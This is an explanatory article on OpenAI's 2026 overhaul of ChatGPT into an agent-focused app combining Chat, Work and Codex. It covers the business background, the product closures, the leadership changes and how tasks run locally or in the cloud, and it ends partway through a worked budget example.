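# OpenAI's 2026 overhaul of ChatGPT into an agent-focused super-app

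## What the Financial Times reported in June 2026

On Sunday 7 June 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was preparing the largest overhaul of ChatGPT, its AI chatbot, since launching it in late 2022. The company wanted to turn ChatGPT into a "superapp" centred on AI agents and coding tools, ahead of a possible stock market listing. Early in 2026, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, figures that Reuters repeated on the day of the Financial Times report. OpenAI shipped the main part of the redesign on 9 July 2026 and has kept changing it since.

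### Agents, Codex and super-apps

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers and other applications. If a user asks about a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent can also search for flights, compare hotels, put the dates in a calendar and ask for approval before paying. Work tasks can involve more steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the announcement of the July release, gives the example of an agent that turns customer research into a campaign brief, makes marketing material from the brief and adapts the material for several countries.

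OpenAI had launched an earlier agent, Operator, in 2025. It tried to browse websites and fill in forms for users, and later became ChatGPT Agent. Neither won many users, according to WIRED's *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer in the title, ran Codex before he took charge of OpenAI's core product and platform. He told WIRED that the earlier agents came too early, when models were so unreliable that OpenAI had to heavily restrict what the agents could do.

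Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which writes software from a programmer's description in ordinary language. In February 2026 OpenAI gave it a desktop app that Fortune (2026) described as more intuitive than earlier versions, and so potentially of interest to people other than software engineers. OpenAI's product announcement, *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), reported more than 5 million weekly users by 2 June. OpenAI also reported that about a fifth of them were analysts, marketers, bankers and other non-developers, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. Even on these figures, Codex had only one weekly user for roughly every 180 of ChatGPT's, which helps explain why OpenAI wanted to put Codex inside ChatGPT.

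A coding agent is useful outside programming because software can do much of what an office worker does at a computer. As Sottiaux described the plan to WIRED, the agent may finish a task by writing a short program, sending a request to another company's system or looking something up on the web. The user asks for the result and sees none of these steps. WIRED's writer added that this was how it was "supposed to work".

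A super-app combines many services in one application that a user would otherwise open separately. The usual examples are China's WeChat and Alipay. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users* that such apps bundle messaging, payments, food delivery, ride-hailing and shopping, so people can get through most of a day without leaving them. Western technology companies have largely failed to build anything similar. Elon Musk has long wanted to turn X, his social network, into a super-app modelled on the Chinese ones.

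Nolan attributes the failure partly to habit, because people in the United States and Europe are used to switching between specialised apps. WIRED's explanation is that WeChat and Alipay built the financial and information systems that modern China runs on, whereas Americans already have Gmail and Instagram accounts, credit cards and the payment app Venmo. Someone who can already pay a friend in seconds gains little from a second way to do it, which probably explains the habit Nolan describes.

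If so, OpenAI cannot simply copy WeChat, because ChatGPT has to plug into services that other companies own, and those companies decide how much it may do there. OpenAI had already run into this problem. In 2025 it invited firms such as Spotify and Booking Holdings to offer small apps inside ChatGPT. Six months later, app makers interviewed for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) described a sluggish start. More than 300 apps existed, but users had trouble finding them, and the partner companies had limited what the apps could do.

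Sottiaux told Nolan that OpenAI was building a "personal AGI", a single interface that grows more capable and more personal the longer someone uses it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He did not present WeChat as the model either. The word "super-app" fits ChatGPT loosely, because OpenAI planned to gather mostly its own AI tools in one place, with other companies' services attached.

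### What the newspaper said was coming

The Financial Times based its report on more than a dozen current and former OpenAI employees, most of whom it did not name. It described a growing conviction inside the company that the future of AI lay with agents that perform tasks rather than chatbots that answer questions. OpenAI was therefore giving Codex more prominence and resources. It was also focusing more on business customers, who already brought in about 40% of its revenue, and competing harder with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To make room, it had sidelined some consumer projects, including a video generator less than a year old, according to the summary by Goria (2026), *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*.

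The newspaper reported that the changes would begin within weeks and would appear first on ChatGPT's website and in its mobile apps. The main release came 32 days later, close to the reported timing, but the order was different. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) recorded that the new agent, ChatGPT Work, began to reach the website and mobile apps on 9 July for the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans only, with Plus and Business to follow within days. OpenAI released the new desktop app on the same day and opened its agent features to every plan, including the free one, so free users who wanted to try the agent in July had to install the desktop app.

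The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that OpenAI was redesigning ChatGPT's interface to steer users toward coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as Booking.com and the design service Canva. The redesign included new features and new prompts, meaning suggestions that ChatGPT shows to users.

Such suggestions address two problems OpenAI had met earlier. Partner apps that people seldom come across need a more visible place, and many consumers had not known what to do with an agent. WIRED mentioned this second problem alongside the weakness of the early models. Sottiaux proposed a gradual solution in which ChatGPT does something small for a user, who gains confidence, asks for something bigger, and then shows friends and family. He also expected the model to teach people as it went along, "almost as a mentor".

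The Financial Times reported that OpenAI intended to drop the prompts over time, betting that its models would work out what a user wanted without them. In *Chat is dead*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler warned that partners should therefore expect to end up in the background again. His warning is reasonable, though the loss may be smaller than he suggests. A hotel site that ChatGPT picks without showing its logo still gets the booking, but it loses control over whether ChatGPT picks it or a competitor.

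The July release already included parts of both stages. ChatGPT could suggest a relevant plugin (OpenAI's name for a connection to an outside service) during a conversation, or choose one itself based on the wording of a request. Users could also pick a specific service by typing "@" and its name.

### Who said it

Two OpenAI executives spoke to the Financial Times on the record. Sottiaux said the company was building toward a point where "you have your own personal agent" that helps at home and at work, and that people would reach it by phone, computer or browser, or by talking to it in the car. Alex Embiricos, the head of enterprise product, said he did not expect "a large number of distinct brands" to survive once artificial general intelligence exists. He thought people would probably then talk to one entity that does whatever they need.

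In the remarks that Siegler quotes at length, both men describe a general direction, but neither gives a date or describes what users would see. Embiricos's forecast also depends on technology that he spoke of as still to come. When WIRED asked Sottiaux about timing in the same month, he would say only "soon". The newspaper's account of the prompts, the choice of partners to promote and the plan to remove the prompts later therefore relies on unnamed sources.

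The most widely repeated line in the report came from a senior OpenAI employee, who told the Financial Times that "chat is dead." The phrase appeared in headlines the same day, including SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s planned ‘superapp’ gets closer as one employee says ‘chat is dead’* (2026). Siegler took the remark as a sign of the thinking inside OpenAI because it came from a senior current employee, but he noted that nothing else in the report suggested ChatGPT would lose its chat feature. He thought chat might become the way into the services that OpenAI really wants people to use.

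The public record supports him. Sottiaux told Nolan two weeks later that the goal was one agent for both quick questions and long tasks, and the July desktop app includes Chat alongside Work and Codex. The quotation is good evidence that at least one senior person had lost interest in the chatbot as a product, but it was wrong about what OpenAI was about to do with the chatbot.

The Financial Times also quoted Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher. She said OpenAI had spent the previous year pursuing ambitious projects while Anthropic tried to make money first. The two were now converging, she said, because both wanted to go public and "investors care more about money than dreams".

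### How much of it was new

Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The lack of confirmation matters less because OpenAI had already made the core of the story public. In March the company confirmed a plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its browser in one desktop application, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Combine ChatGPT, Codex and Browser into One Superapp* (2026). On 2 June, five days before the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI said on a livestream that it would put Codex into the ChatGPT app everywhere "in the next few weeks".

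9to5Mac's *OpenAI putting Codex inside ChatGPT, 6 new business plugins now available* took that promise to mean that ChatGPT would gain some Codex functions while the two apps stayed separate. The Information, a technology news site, reported the next day that OpenAI would combine them. OpenAI did combine the apps on the desktop in July, when an update turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT app.

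The Financial Times reported the prompts and their planned removal, which OpenAI had not announced in March or on the June livestream. These details showed how the company meant to move people from one kind of use to another. Siegler undersold the report a little in finding that, apart from the quotation, it contained little that was new to people who follow the company.

SiliconANGLE was more sceptical, calling the plan a packaging and revenue play without any game-changing new capability. Sottiaux partly conceded this, telling WIRED that much of what ChatGPT users would get was "already available in the Codex app". But the packaging mattered because ChatGPT had 180 times the audience of Codex. For most people who used ChatGPT in June, an agent that could work through their files for an hour was new, even if programmers had had one since the winter. The July release also came with a new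 model, GPT-5.6, so by then the change went beyond packaging.

### Timeline, March to December 2026

- 19 March: OpenAI confirms its plan for a single desktop "superapp".
- April: OpenAI discontinues Sora, its video generator.
- May: OpenAI reorganises its product leadership around the combined product.
- 2 June: OpenAI promises Codex inside ChatGPT within weeks.
- 3 June: The Information reports that OpenAI will combine the two products.
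- 7 June: The Financial Times publishes its report on the overhaul.
- 8 June: OpenAI announces a confidential S-1, a draft registration for a share offering, and leaves the timing open, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.
- Late June: The New York Times reports that OpenAI is leaning toward a listing in 2027, a story that Quartz (2026) relayed.
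- 9 July: OpenAI releases ChatGPT Work and the new desktop app, renames the old one ChatGPT Classic and begins to retire Atlas, its browser.
- 15 September: Chief executive Sam Altman says the window for a listing has moved to 2027, as covered by Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.
- 29 September: OpenAI introduces dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers.
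- 27 October: OpenAI adds plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, MacRumors reports.
- 1 December: The expected listing date is now the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).
- Early December: A fuller plugin for Salesforce, the customer-records system, enters beta in ChatGPT, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026).

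## How OpenAI came to bet on a single product

OpenAI spent 2025 adding products. It launched the Sora video app in September and the Atlas browser in October, built shopping features into ChatGPT, including a checkout it later dropped, and worked on a hardware device with the designer Jony Ive. Altman compared the approach to "betting on a series of startups" inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

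Unlike most startups, OpenAI's teams shared one supply of computing power, and current and former employees told the Journal that the company often moved it between teams at short notice. They also found the company's overall direction hard to follow. The Sora team was in the research department even though its job was to ship one of OpenAI's most prominent consumer products. After the company added the Codex desktop app in February 2026, someone who wanted to chat, browse and write software with OpenAI's tools needed three desktop programs.

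In December, Altman had already declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and told staff to refocus on the core ChatGPT experience, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. ChatGPT was losing ground to Google. Its share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to May 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to the traffic firm SimilarWeb. ChatGPT still had three times as many visits as Gemini.

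### Anthropic's gains at work

While Google competed for ChatGPT's general audience, Anthropic was winning business customers, largely with its coding agent, Claude Code. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code's sales were running at more than $2.5 billion a year, twice the rate at the start of January. Business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled over the same period, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*, and more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic.

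By then Anthropic had also begun to sell the same technology to people who do not program. Claude Cowork, launched on 12 January, can read, edit and create files on a user's computer. Anthropic called it "Claude Code for the rest of your work" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*).

The programmer Simon Willison had long argued that Claude Code was a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. It could do almost anything on a computer by running code or typing commands, provided the user knew how to ask. On the day Cowork launched, Willison (2026) wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that Claude Code needed a friendlier interface. Anthropic at first offered Cowork only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, but within four days extended it to those paying $20.

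OpenAI did the same six months later, when it turned Codex into the basis of ChatGPT Work. Anthropic was also ahead in combining its products, as it already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in one desktop app.

### The March plan

Fidji Simo ran OpenAI's applications business and was in effect Altman's deputy. In March she told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI must not miss its chance because of "side quests". She wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were reviewing which projects to scale back.

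Simo then told employees in a memo, "We realised we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks," according to the Journal, as cited in Reuters' *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (2026). She wrote that this fragmentation had slowed the company down. A stack is the set of software layers underneath an app, so she was objecting to duplicated engineering as well as clutter on the user's screen. On X, she described the change as a normal shift from exploring to refocusing, and said a company should "double down" when a new bet starts to work, as Codex had.

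The remedy was a single desktop app combining ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, would temporarily oversee the overhaul, while Simo led the sales team as it prepared to market the app. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser*, OpenAI planned to begin with Codex, add agent features for non-coding work, and then merge ChatGPT and Atlas into it.

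Under this first plan, the mobile ChatGPT app would stay as it was, but OpenAI brought ChatGPT Work to phones in July and was gradually releasing a redesigned mobile app by early December. A desktop program suits programmers, who already work at a computer, but restricting the changes to desktop probably became impractical once OpenAI was aiming at ChatGPT's whole audience.

In March, little suggested that Codex appealed to anyone but developers. The Decoder guessed that tasks other than coding made up a low single-digit percentage of its use. OpenAI's June figure was that about a fifth of Codex users were not developers, but this counts people rather than tasks, so the two numbers are hard to compare. Simo was betting that Codex could appeal to more people, and Cowork was the closest evidence that office workers might want such a tool.

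### What OpenAI closed, and why

On 24 March, five days after confirming the desktop plan, OpenAI announced the end of Sora. It said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* also cited growing demand for computing power and said Sora's researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model, according to its help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

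The app's record makes that explanation believable. Sora had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had dropped 45%. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at about a million and soon fell by more than half, and that the app lost roughly $1 million a day. Each clip took minutes to generate and used far more processing power than text or a still image. Before announcing the closure, OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's capacity to a new model, code-named Spud, that would run its coding and business products.

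In mid-March, OpenAI reportedly still planned to keep video generation by moving it into ChatGPT. The Sora team had proposed training a new model for this, but the company balked at the cost. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that OpenAI gave up the plans for video inside ChatGPT along with the Sora app, and described the company as being in a "frenzy to turn a profit, or at least lose less money".

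The closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, so OpenAI had nothing to pay back. Disney would not have received a cash fee for the licence, because the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

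OpenAI also halted OpenAI for Science, its scientific research programme, and began to retire Atlas in July. It shelved an "adult mode" for ChatGPT as well. The Next Web counts this among the "side quests" but attributes its end to objections from staff, advisers and investors, so the shortage of computing power does not explain every cut.

### The April Codex update

The first visible piece of the super-app was an update to Codex on 16 April. Codex could now operate a Mac by reading the screen, clicking and typing with its own cursor, so several agents could work in the background while the user did something else. It could also generate images, remember a user's preferences, schedule its own work, and resume long tasks days or weeks later. OpenAI also added more than 90 plugins and a built-in browser. The browser was at first useful mainly for web pages still in development, but OpenAI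 promised in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) that the agent would later be able to control it fully.

Much of this has little to do with programming. In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex finds the comments in Google Docs that need a reply, gathers background from Slack and the note-taking app Notion, and returns a prioritized to-do list. An office manager could use that as readily as an engineer, but OpenAI addressed the update to the more than 3 million developers who used Codex each week.

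"This release is about developers," Sottiaux, then head of Codex, said at a press briefing, adding that OpenAI would bring it to a wider audience later, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Codex Into AI ‘Super-App’ for Millions of Developers* quotes him more fully, calling it "the sneaky thing where we're building the super app out in the open" and saying the app would evolve out of Codex.

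Starting with programmers let OpenAI test the agent on people who already knew how to use one. Sottiaux later said in *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet* that OpenAI ships in small steps because the field changes too quickly to risk one large launch that turns out to be a mistake. His Codex team had about 40 people in April. The project gained resources as OpenAI closed other projects, he said, but the core team was still fairly small in June.

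### The May reorganisation

Simo went on medical leave at the start of April, and Brockman took over product strategy in her absence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects in the same round of changes.

In May, OpenAI made Brockman's role permanent and put ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API into one product organisation. In a memo seen by WIRED, he wrote that OpenAI would invest in a single agentic platform and "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all". Both the reorganisation and the goal of a product "for all" went beyond the March plan, which was to combine apps into one program for Macs and PCs.

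Four groups reported to Brockman. Sottiaux, the engineer who built OpenAI's coding agent, took the core product and platform for consumers, businesses and developers, including ChatGPT, the company's most popular product. Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth and was the executive most closely associated with it, moved to products for large companies and critical industries. Ashley Alexander got consumer products, and Vijaye Raji got infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product*.

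Brockman gave a practical reason for the merger on a podcast, saying that OpenAI's computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". If the company could not run both as separate products, it made sense to build one agent that did both jobs. The Next Web added a financial motive, that institutional investors would find one platform easier to understand than a collection of apps.

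Some of the people behind the closed projects had already gone. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left in April, as did Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who had moved to the science programme. The technology chief for business applications also left that month.

### Were OpenAI and Anthropic converging?

Jenny Xiao, the investor who told the Financial Times that the two companies were converging, gave a simpler reason, that both wanted to go public. She was an early OpenAI employee, but her firm's latest fund has backers who are researchers and executives at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025), so she has no obvious reason to favour either.

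Her claim can be set against what the two companies offered in the first half of 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT | Claude |
| Coding agent | Codex | Claude Code |
| Agent for other office work | Codex, after the April update | Claude Cowork, from January |
| Image generation | Yes | No |
| Video generation | Sora, until April | No |
| Advertising | Yes | Promised to keep Claude free of ads |

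Xiao was right about work products, although OpenAI changed more than Anthropic did. OpenAI copied Anthropic's single desktop app and its progression from a coding agent to an office agent. Anthropic made a smaller change when it extended Cowork beyond programmers. OpenAI's revenue also shifted toward business customers, who brought in about 40% of it when the Financial Times published its report in June. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told investors that the enterprise business had become bigger than the consumer one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

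OpenAI's consumer business fits her argument less well. OpenAI kept image generation, while Anthropic had deliberately stayed out of image, audio and video generation. OpenAI also put advertising under one of Brockman's four groups, and it still had hundreds of millions of users to earn money from. A company that sells advertising has reason to want people to spend time in its app, while one that depends on business contracts mainly needs its product to get the work done.

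Xiao's explanation of the motive is harder to check. Simo blamed lost focus and Anthropic's lead, and Brockman blamed scarce computing power. Neither reason depends on a share listing, though preparing for one would make both more pressing. By late August OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027 instead of late 2026, yet in September it extended the product again with dots, its always-on agents. If the listing had been the main reason for the overhaul, the delay might have eased the pressure. But the September expansion is weak evidence against Xiao's explanation, because OpenAI still intends to list and Anthropic has been preparing its own offering.

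The two companies were competing for the same money by late summer. Parekh put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August, up 35% so far that quarter, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic. He linked the increase to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI priced well below Anthropic's best model.

### Who runs the product now

On 9 July, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, Simo announced that her chronic illness had worsened and that she would become a part-time adviser rather than return to her post. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that OpenAI split her duties three ways, with Brockman keeping the product side. Platformer judged in *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* that her exit left the company's focus in flux.

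Authority became more concentrated. Lightcap announced his departure in August, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left the same week after less than a year. Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz, replaced her. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) said Brockman was rebuilding the leadership in the hope of overtaking Anthropic among business customers. Another source called the exits an overdue clearing out of underperformers. Brockman's own explanation was that the way OpenAI deploys its technology was changing fast. Sales performance does not explain why the heads of ethics and of safety systems also left around this time.

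Altman remains chief executive, but Brockman now runs most of the commercial operation as well as the product. Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president, agreed in November to become OpenAI's chief corporate affairs officer, and she too was to report to Brockman, according to *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026).

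## How Chat, Work and Codex fit together in the new app

In March, OpenAI planned to replace three desktop programs with one. The app it released for macOS and Windows on 9 July 2026 is a single program with three parts. Chat answers questions, searches the web and helps with brainstorming. Work takes on longer tasks, such as researching a market or analysing a month's budget, and produces a document, spreadsheet, presentation or small website. Codex writes and debugs software, runs tests and reviews changes to a project's code.

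Users first choose ChatGPT or Codex from a menu, and within ChatGPT they use a toggle to choose Chat or Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date this layout to 16 July, a week after the launch, when the company was already responding to complaints about the first version.

Work is technically closer to Codex than to Chat, although the menu places it beside Chat. Work and Codex run on the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, and they share a usage allowance. They also share a choice of models that Chat lacks. In early December, subscribers with access could pick GPT-6.2 Astra for a Work or Codex task but not for an ordinary chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, called Work on a user's own computer "essentially Codex" without the programming controls that might deter a non-developer.

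The July app fell short of the single agent that Brockman had promised in May. In *After the Merger*, the developer Vaughan said it consolidated distribution rather than features. He recommends that programmers explore a problem in Chat, have Work collect the background from Slack and other services into a brief, and then give the brief to Codex. This routine is sensible, but the user has to transfer the task from one part of the app to the next. Brockman has said that Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026, though OpenAI's documentation still described them as separate at the start of December.

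### Plans and platforms

Every plan got Chat, Work and Codex in the desktop app on 9 July. On the web and on phones, OpenAI released Work in stages. Plus and Business got it a few days after the first plans, and OpenAI left out Free and Go, the cheapest paid plan. Companies and universities on the Enterprise and Edu plans had a two-week preview on web and mobile, during which Work stayed off unless an administrator enabled it. OpenAI then turned it on automatically for organizations that had not opted out.

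Even the desktop release was a little untidy, because the Windows link on the download page still led to the Codex app when The Decoder wrote its launch report, *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*.

In July, Codex was a desktop product. The website and mobile app had no Codex option in their menus, although users could control Codex on a computer from their phones. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced Codex Cloud, which lets people start and continue coding tasks on the web and on phones. In late November, OpenAI's help page *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* still said that users could not select Codex on the web or on phones.

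Linux users on certain versions of Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora got a public preview of the desktop app on 14 August. The preview could act inside a browser but could not yet control other programs on the computer.

By December, how users reached Work in the mobile app depended on which version they had. The older layout had a dropdown for Chat and Work. In the redesigned app, users started a new chat, tapped the message box and then tapped the model's name.

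### Where tasks run and where their history goes

A task runs either in the cloud, on computers that OpenAI manages, or locally, on the user's own machine. Work on the web and on phones always runs in the cloud and cannot directly open files on the user's computer. In the desktop app, users can choose either option for each new task. To sort a folder of invoices, a user would run the task locally and give ChatGPT permission to use that folder. A long research task suits the cloud better because it can continue after the user closes the laptop.

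This choice also determines where the conversation appears afterwards, as OpenAI documented the product in early December.

| Type of conversation | Where it runs | Where the user finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | OpenAI's computers | Web, mobile and desktop |
| Work, cloud | OpenAI's computers | Web, mobile and desktop |
| Work, local | The user's computer | The desktop app on that computer |
| Codex, local | The user's computer | The Codex view on that computer, or the Remote tab on a phone |
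| Codex Cloud | OpenAI's computers | Codex on desktop, web and mobile |

At launch, cloud tasks did not fully sync. In help text from that week, preserved by Willison (2026), OpenAI warned that "cloud Work conversations do not appear in desktop Work", so a user could start a report on a phone and fail to find it on a laptop. The 16 July update fixed this and put Chat and Work conversations in one list called Recents. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a post in which Sottiaux conceded that OpenAI had not got the app "totally quite right on the first try".

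In August, Shlok found no way to move a local task to the cloud, so someone who starts one at the office cannot continue it on a phone on the way home.

In local mode, the agent acts on the user's machine, but not all the data stays there. OpenAI warns that it may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally. Some data has to be sent to OpenAI anyway, because the model runs on its servers and must receive anything it processes. People who choose local mode to keep a confidential document away from OpenAI would get less protection than the name suggests.

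Projects keep related chats, files and instructions together. A user can start either an ordinary chat or a Work task from an existing project, and the task draws on the project's material. Work is unavailable in projects set to "project-only memory", which stops ChatGPT from carrying information between the project and other conversations.

Codex keeps its own history, so its conversations do not appear in Recents. Before the merger, the Codex app already let programmers run a task directly in the project's folder, in a separate working copy on the same computer, or remotely. Codex Cloud gives each remote task its own isolated workspace and keeps running while the user's computer is asleep. Users must set up an environment on the desktop or web, with the project's code and tools, before they can start a task in it from a phone.

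Organisations can restrict where their employees' tasks run. If an administrator enables local Work but disables cloud Work, staff can use the agent in the desktop app but cannot start cloud tasks. Local Codex has a separate switch, and Chat stays available whatever the administrator chooses.

### Reaching a desktop Codex task from a phone

OpenAI added remote control of Codex to the ChatGPT mobile app in May, two months before the merger. The first version worked with Macs, and by 25 June the feature was generally available on every plan for Mac and Windows computers.

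To connect a phone to a computer, the user opens the Codex mobile setup on the computer, scans a QR code with the phone and confirms the connection. Each pairing links one phone to one computer. The phone then loads the current state of Codex from the computer, as described in MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026). The user can also send Codex new instructions from the phone.

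Codex does the coding on the computer, not the phone. It continues to use the computer's files, login credentials, permissions and tools, according to OpenAI's *Remote connections*. mcp.directory's *Codex Remote* (2026) explains that messages between the devices pass through an intermediate server, called a relay, so the computer does not have to accept direct connections from the internet.

A programmer can leave Codex fixing a bug on an office computer and supervise it from a phone. When Codex reaches a command that needs approval, the phone shows a notification. The programmer checks the proposed change and approves the command, Codex runs it on the office computer, and the test results appear on the phone. This stops working if the computer goes to sleep, whereas a task in Codex Cloud would continue.

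Opening a desktop task in the Remote tab does not copy it into the phone's ordinary chat history. Signing out turns off remote control but keeps the pairing for next time.

### The retirement of Atlas

Atlas, the browser in the March plan, launched first on the Mac. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI promised versions for Windows, iPhones and Android phones. But on 9 July 2026 it announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, and it cancelled the Windows version, according to the technology site tbreak.

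OpenAI moved the functions of Atlas into the desktop app and an extension for Google Chrome. The app has a built-in browser in which ChatGPT can visit websites, use online tools and edit files in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365. The extension puts ChatGPT in a sidebar and lets the agent work with the tabs a person already has open. On 31 August OpenAI made the extension available for Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, though Opera users do not get the side chat.

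For everyday browsing, the extension is probably the better replacement. Atlas users had to give up their usual browser. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* pointed out that the extension lets Chrome users keep theirs. The built-in browser makes more sense for a specific task, since the agent and the web page are in the same window.

Bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history did not transfer automatically from Atlas. Before the deadline, users could export passwords and cookies to the new desktop app and bookmarks to Chrome, but they had to save any important open pages themselves. ChatGPT conversations were not lost because OpenAI stored them separately from the browser's data.

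People who missed the deadline could no longer open Atlas to retrieve data on their own computers. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, one user asked OpenAI for an offline export tool. OpenAI later advised users in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* to contact its support staff, but did not guarantee recovery.

### Updating with both old apps installed

Codex users received the new ChatGPT app as an ordinary update, while users of the old ChatGPT app had to download it separately. Vaughan found that the Mac version kept Codex's internal identifier. The app's origin in Codex may explain why it launched without a proper view of users' existing ChatGPT conversations.

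A Plus subscriber might have both apps on her Mac, using ChatGPT to draft letters and Codex to maintain a small website. When she installs the Codex update on 9 July, the Codex app is renamed ChatGPT and opens in the Codex view, with her coding chats and projects intact. Her old ChatGPT app stays on the computer under the name ChatGPT Classic. She can keep Codex as the new app's opening view and choose the old Codex icon.

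In the first week, her earlier ChatGPT conversations and projects are missing from the new app's sidebar, but she can still find them in Classic. She can use Work on the Mac immediately. On her phone she has to wait for the Plus rollout, and tasks she starts there before 16 July don't appear on the Mac. After that day's update, her old conversations, projects and cloud tasks appear in the new app. Her website work stays in the separate Codex view.

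A Mac user who usually opens Codex with a terminal command may end up with a third icon. The command looked for an app named Codex, didn't find one, and downloaded another copy of the new app under the old name. Vaughan's remedy was to delete the duplicate and open the ChatGPT app directly until OpenAI fixed the command.

She did not have to leave Classic in July. OpenAI promised it model updates, bug fixes and security patches, but reserved Work and the new Codex features for the new app. By early November, however, Classic had not received a new model "in a while", according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026), and OpenAI had scheduled its shutdown for 30 January 2027.

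## How ChatGPT Work carries out a task

Suppose a financial analyst has to explain October's spending at a meeting on Thursday. Her spreadsheet lists planned and actual spending for four departments, and the reasons for any overspending are somewhere in her email. She attaches the spreadsheet to a Work task and asks for five slides that compare spending with the budget and explain any department that went more than 5% over.

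| Department | Budget | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | $80,000 | $96,000 | +$16,000 |
| Engineering | $200,000 | $190,000 | −$10,000 |
| Sales | $120,000 | $124,000 | +$4,000 |
| Operations | $60,000 | $61,000 | +$1,000 |
| Total | $460,000 | $471,000 | +$11,000 |

Only Marketing, which is 20% over budget, needs an explanation. OpenAI listed a month-end budget variance among its suggested first tasks for Work, and advised people to start with something they know well. That is sensible, because an analyst who knows roughly how much the company spent in October will notice a wrong total.

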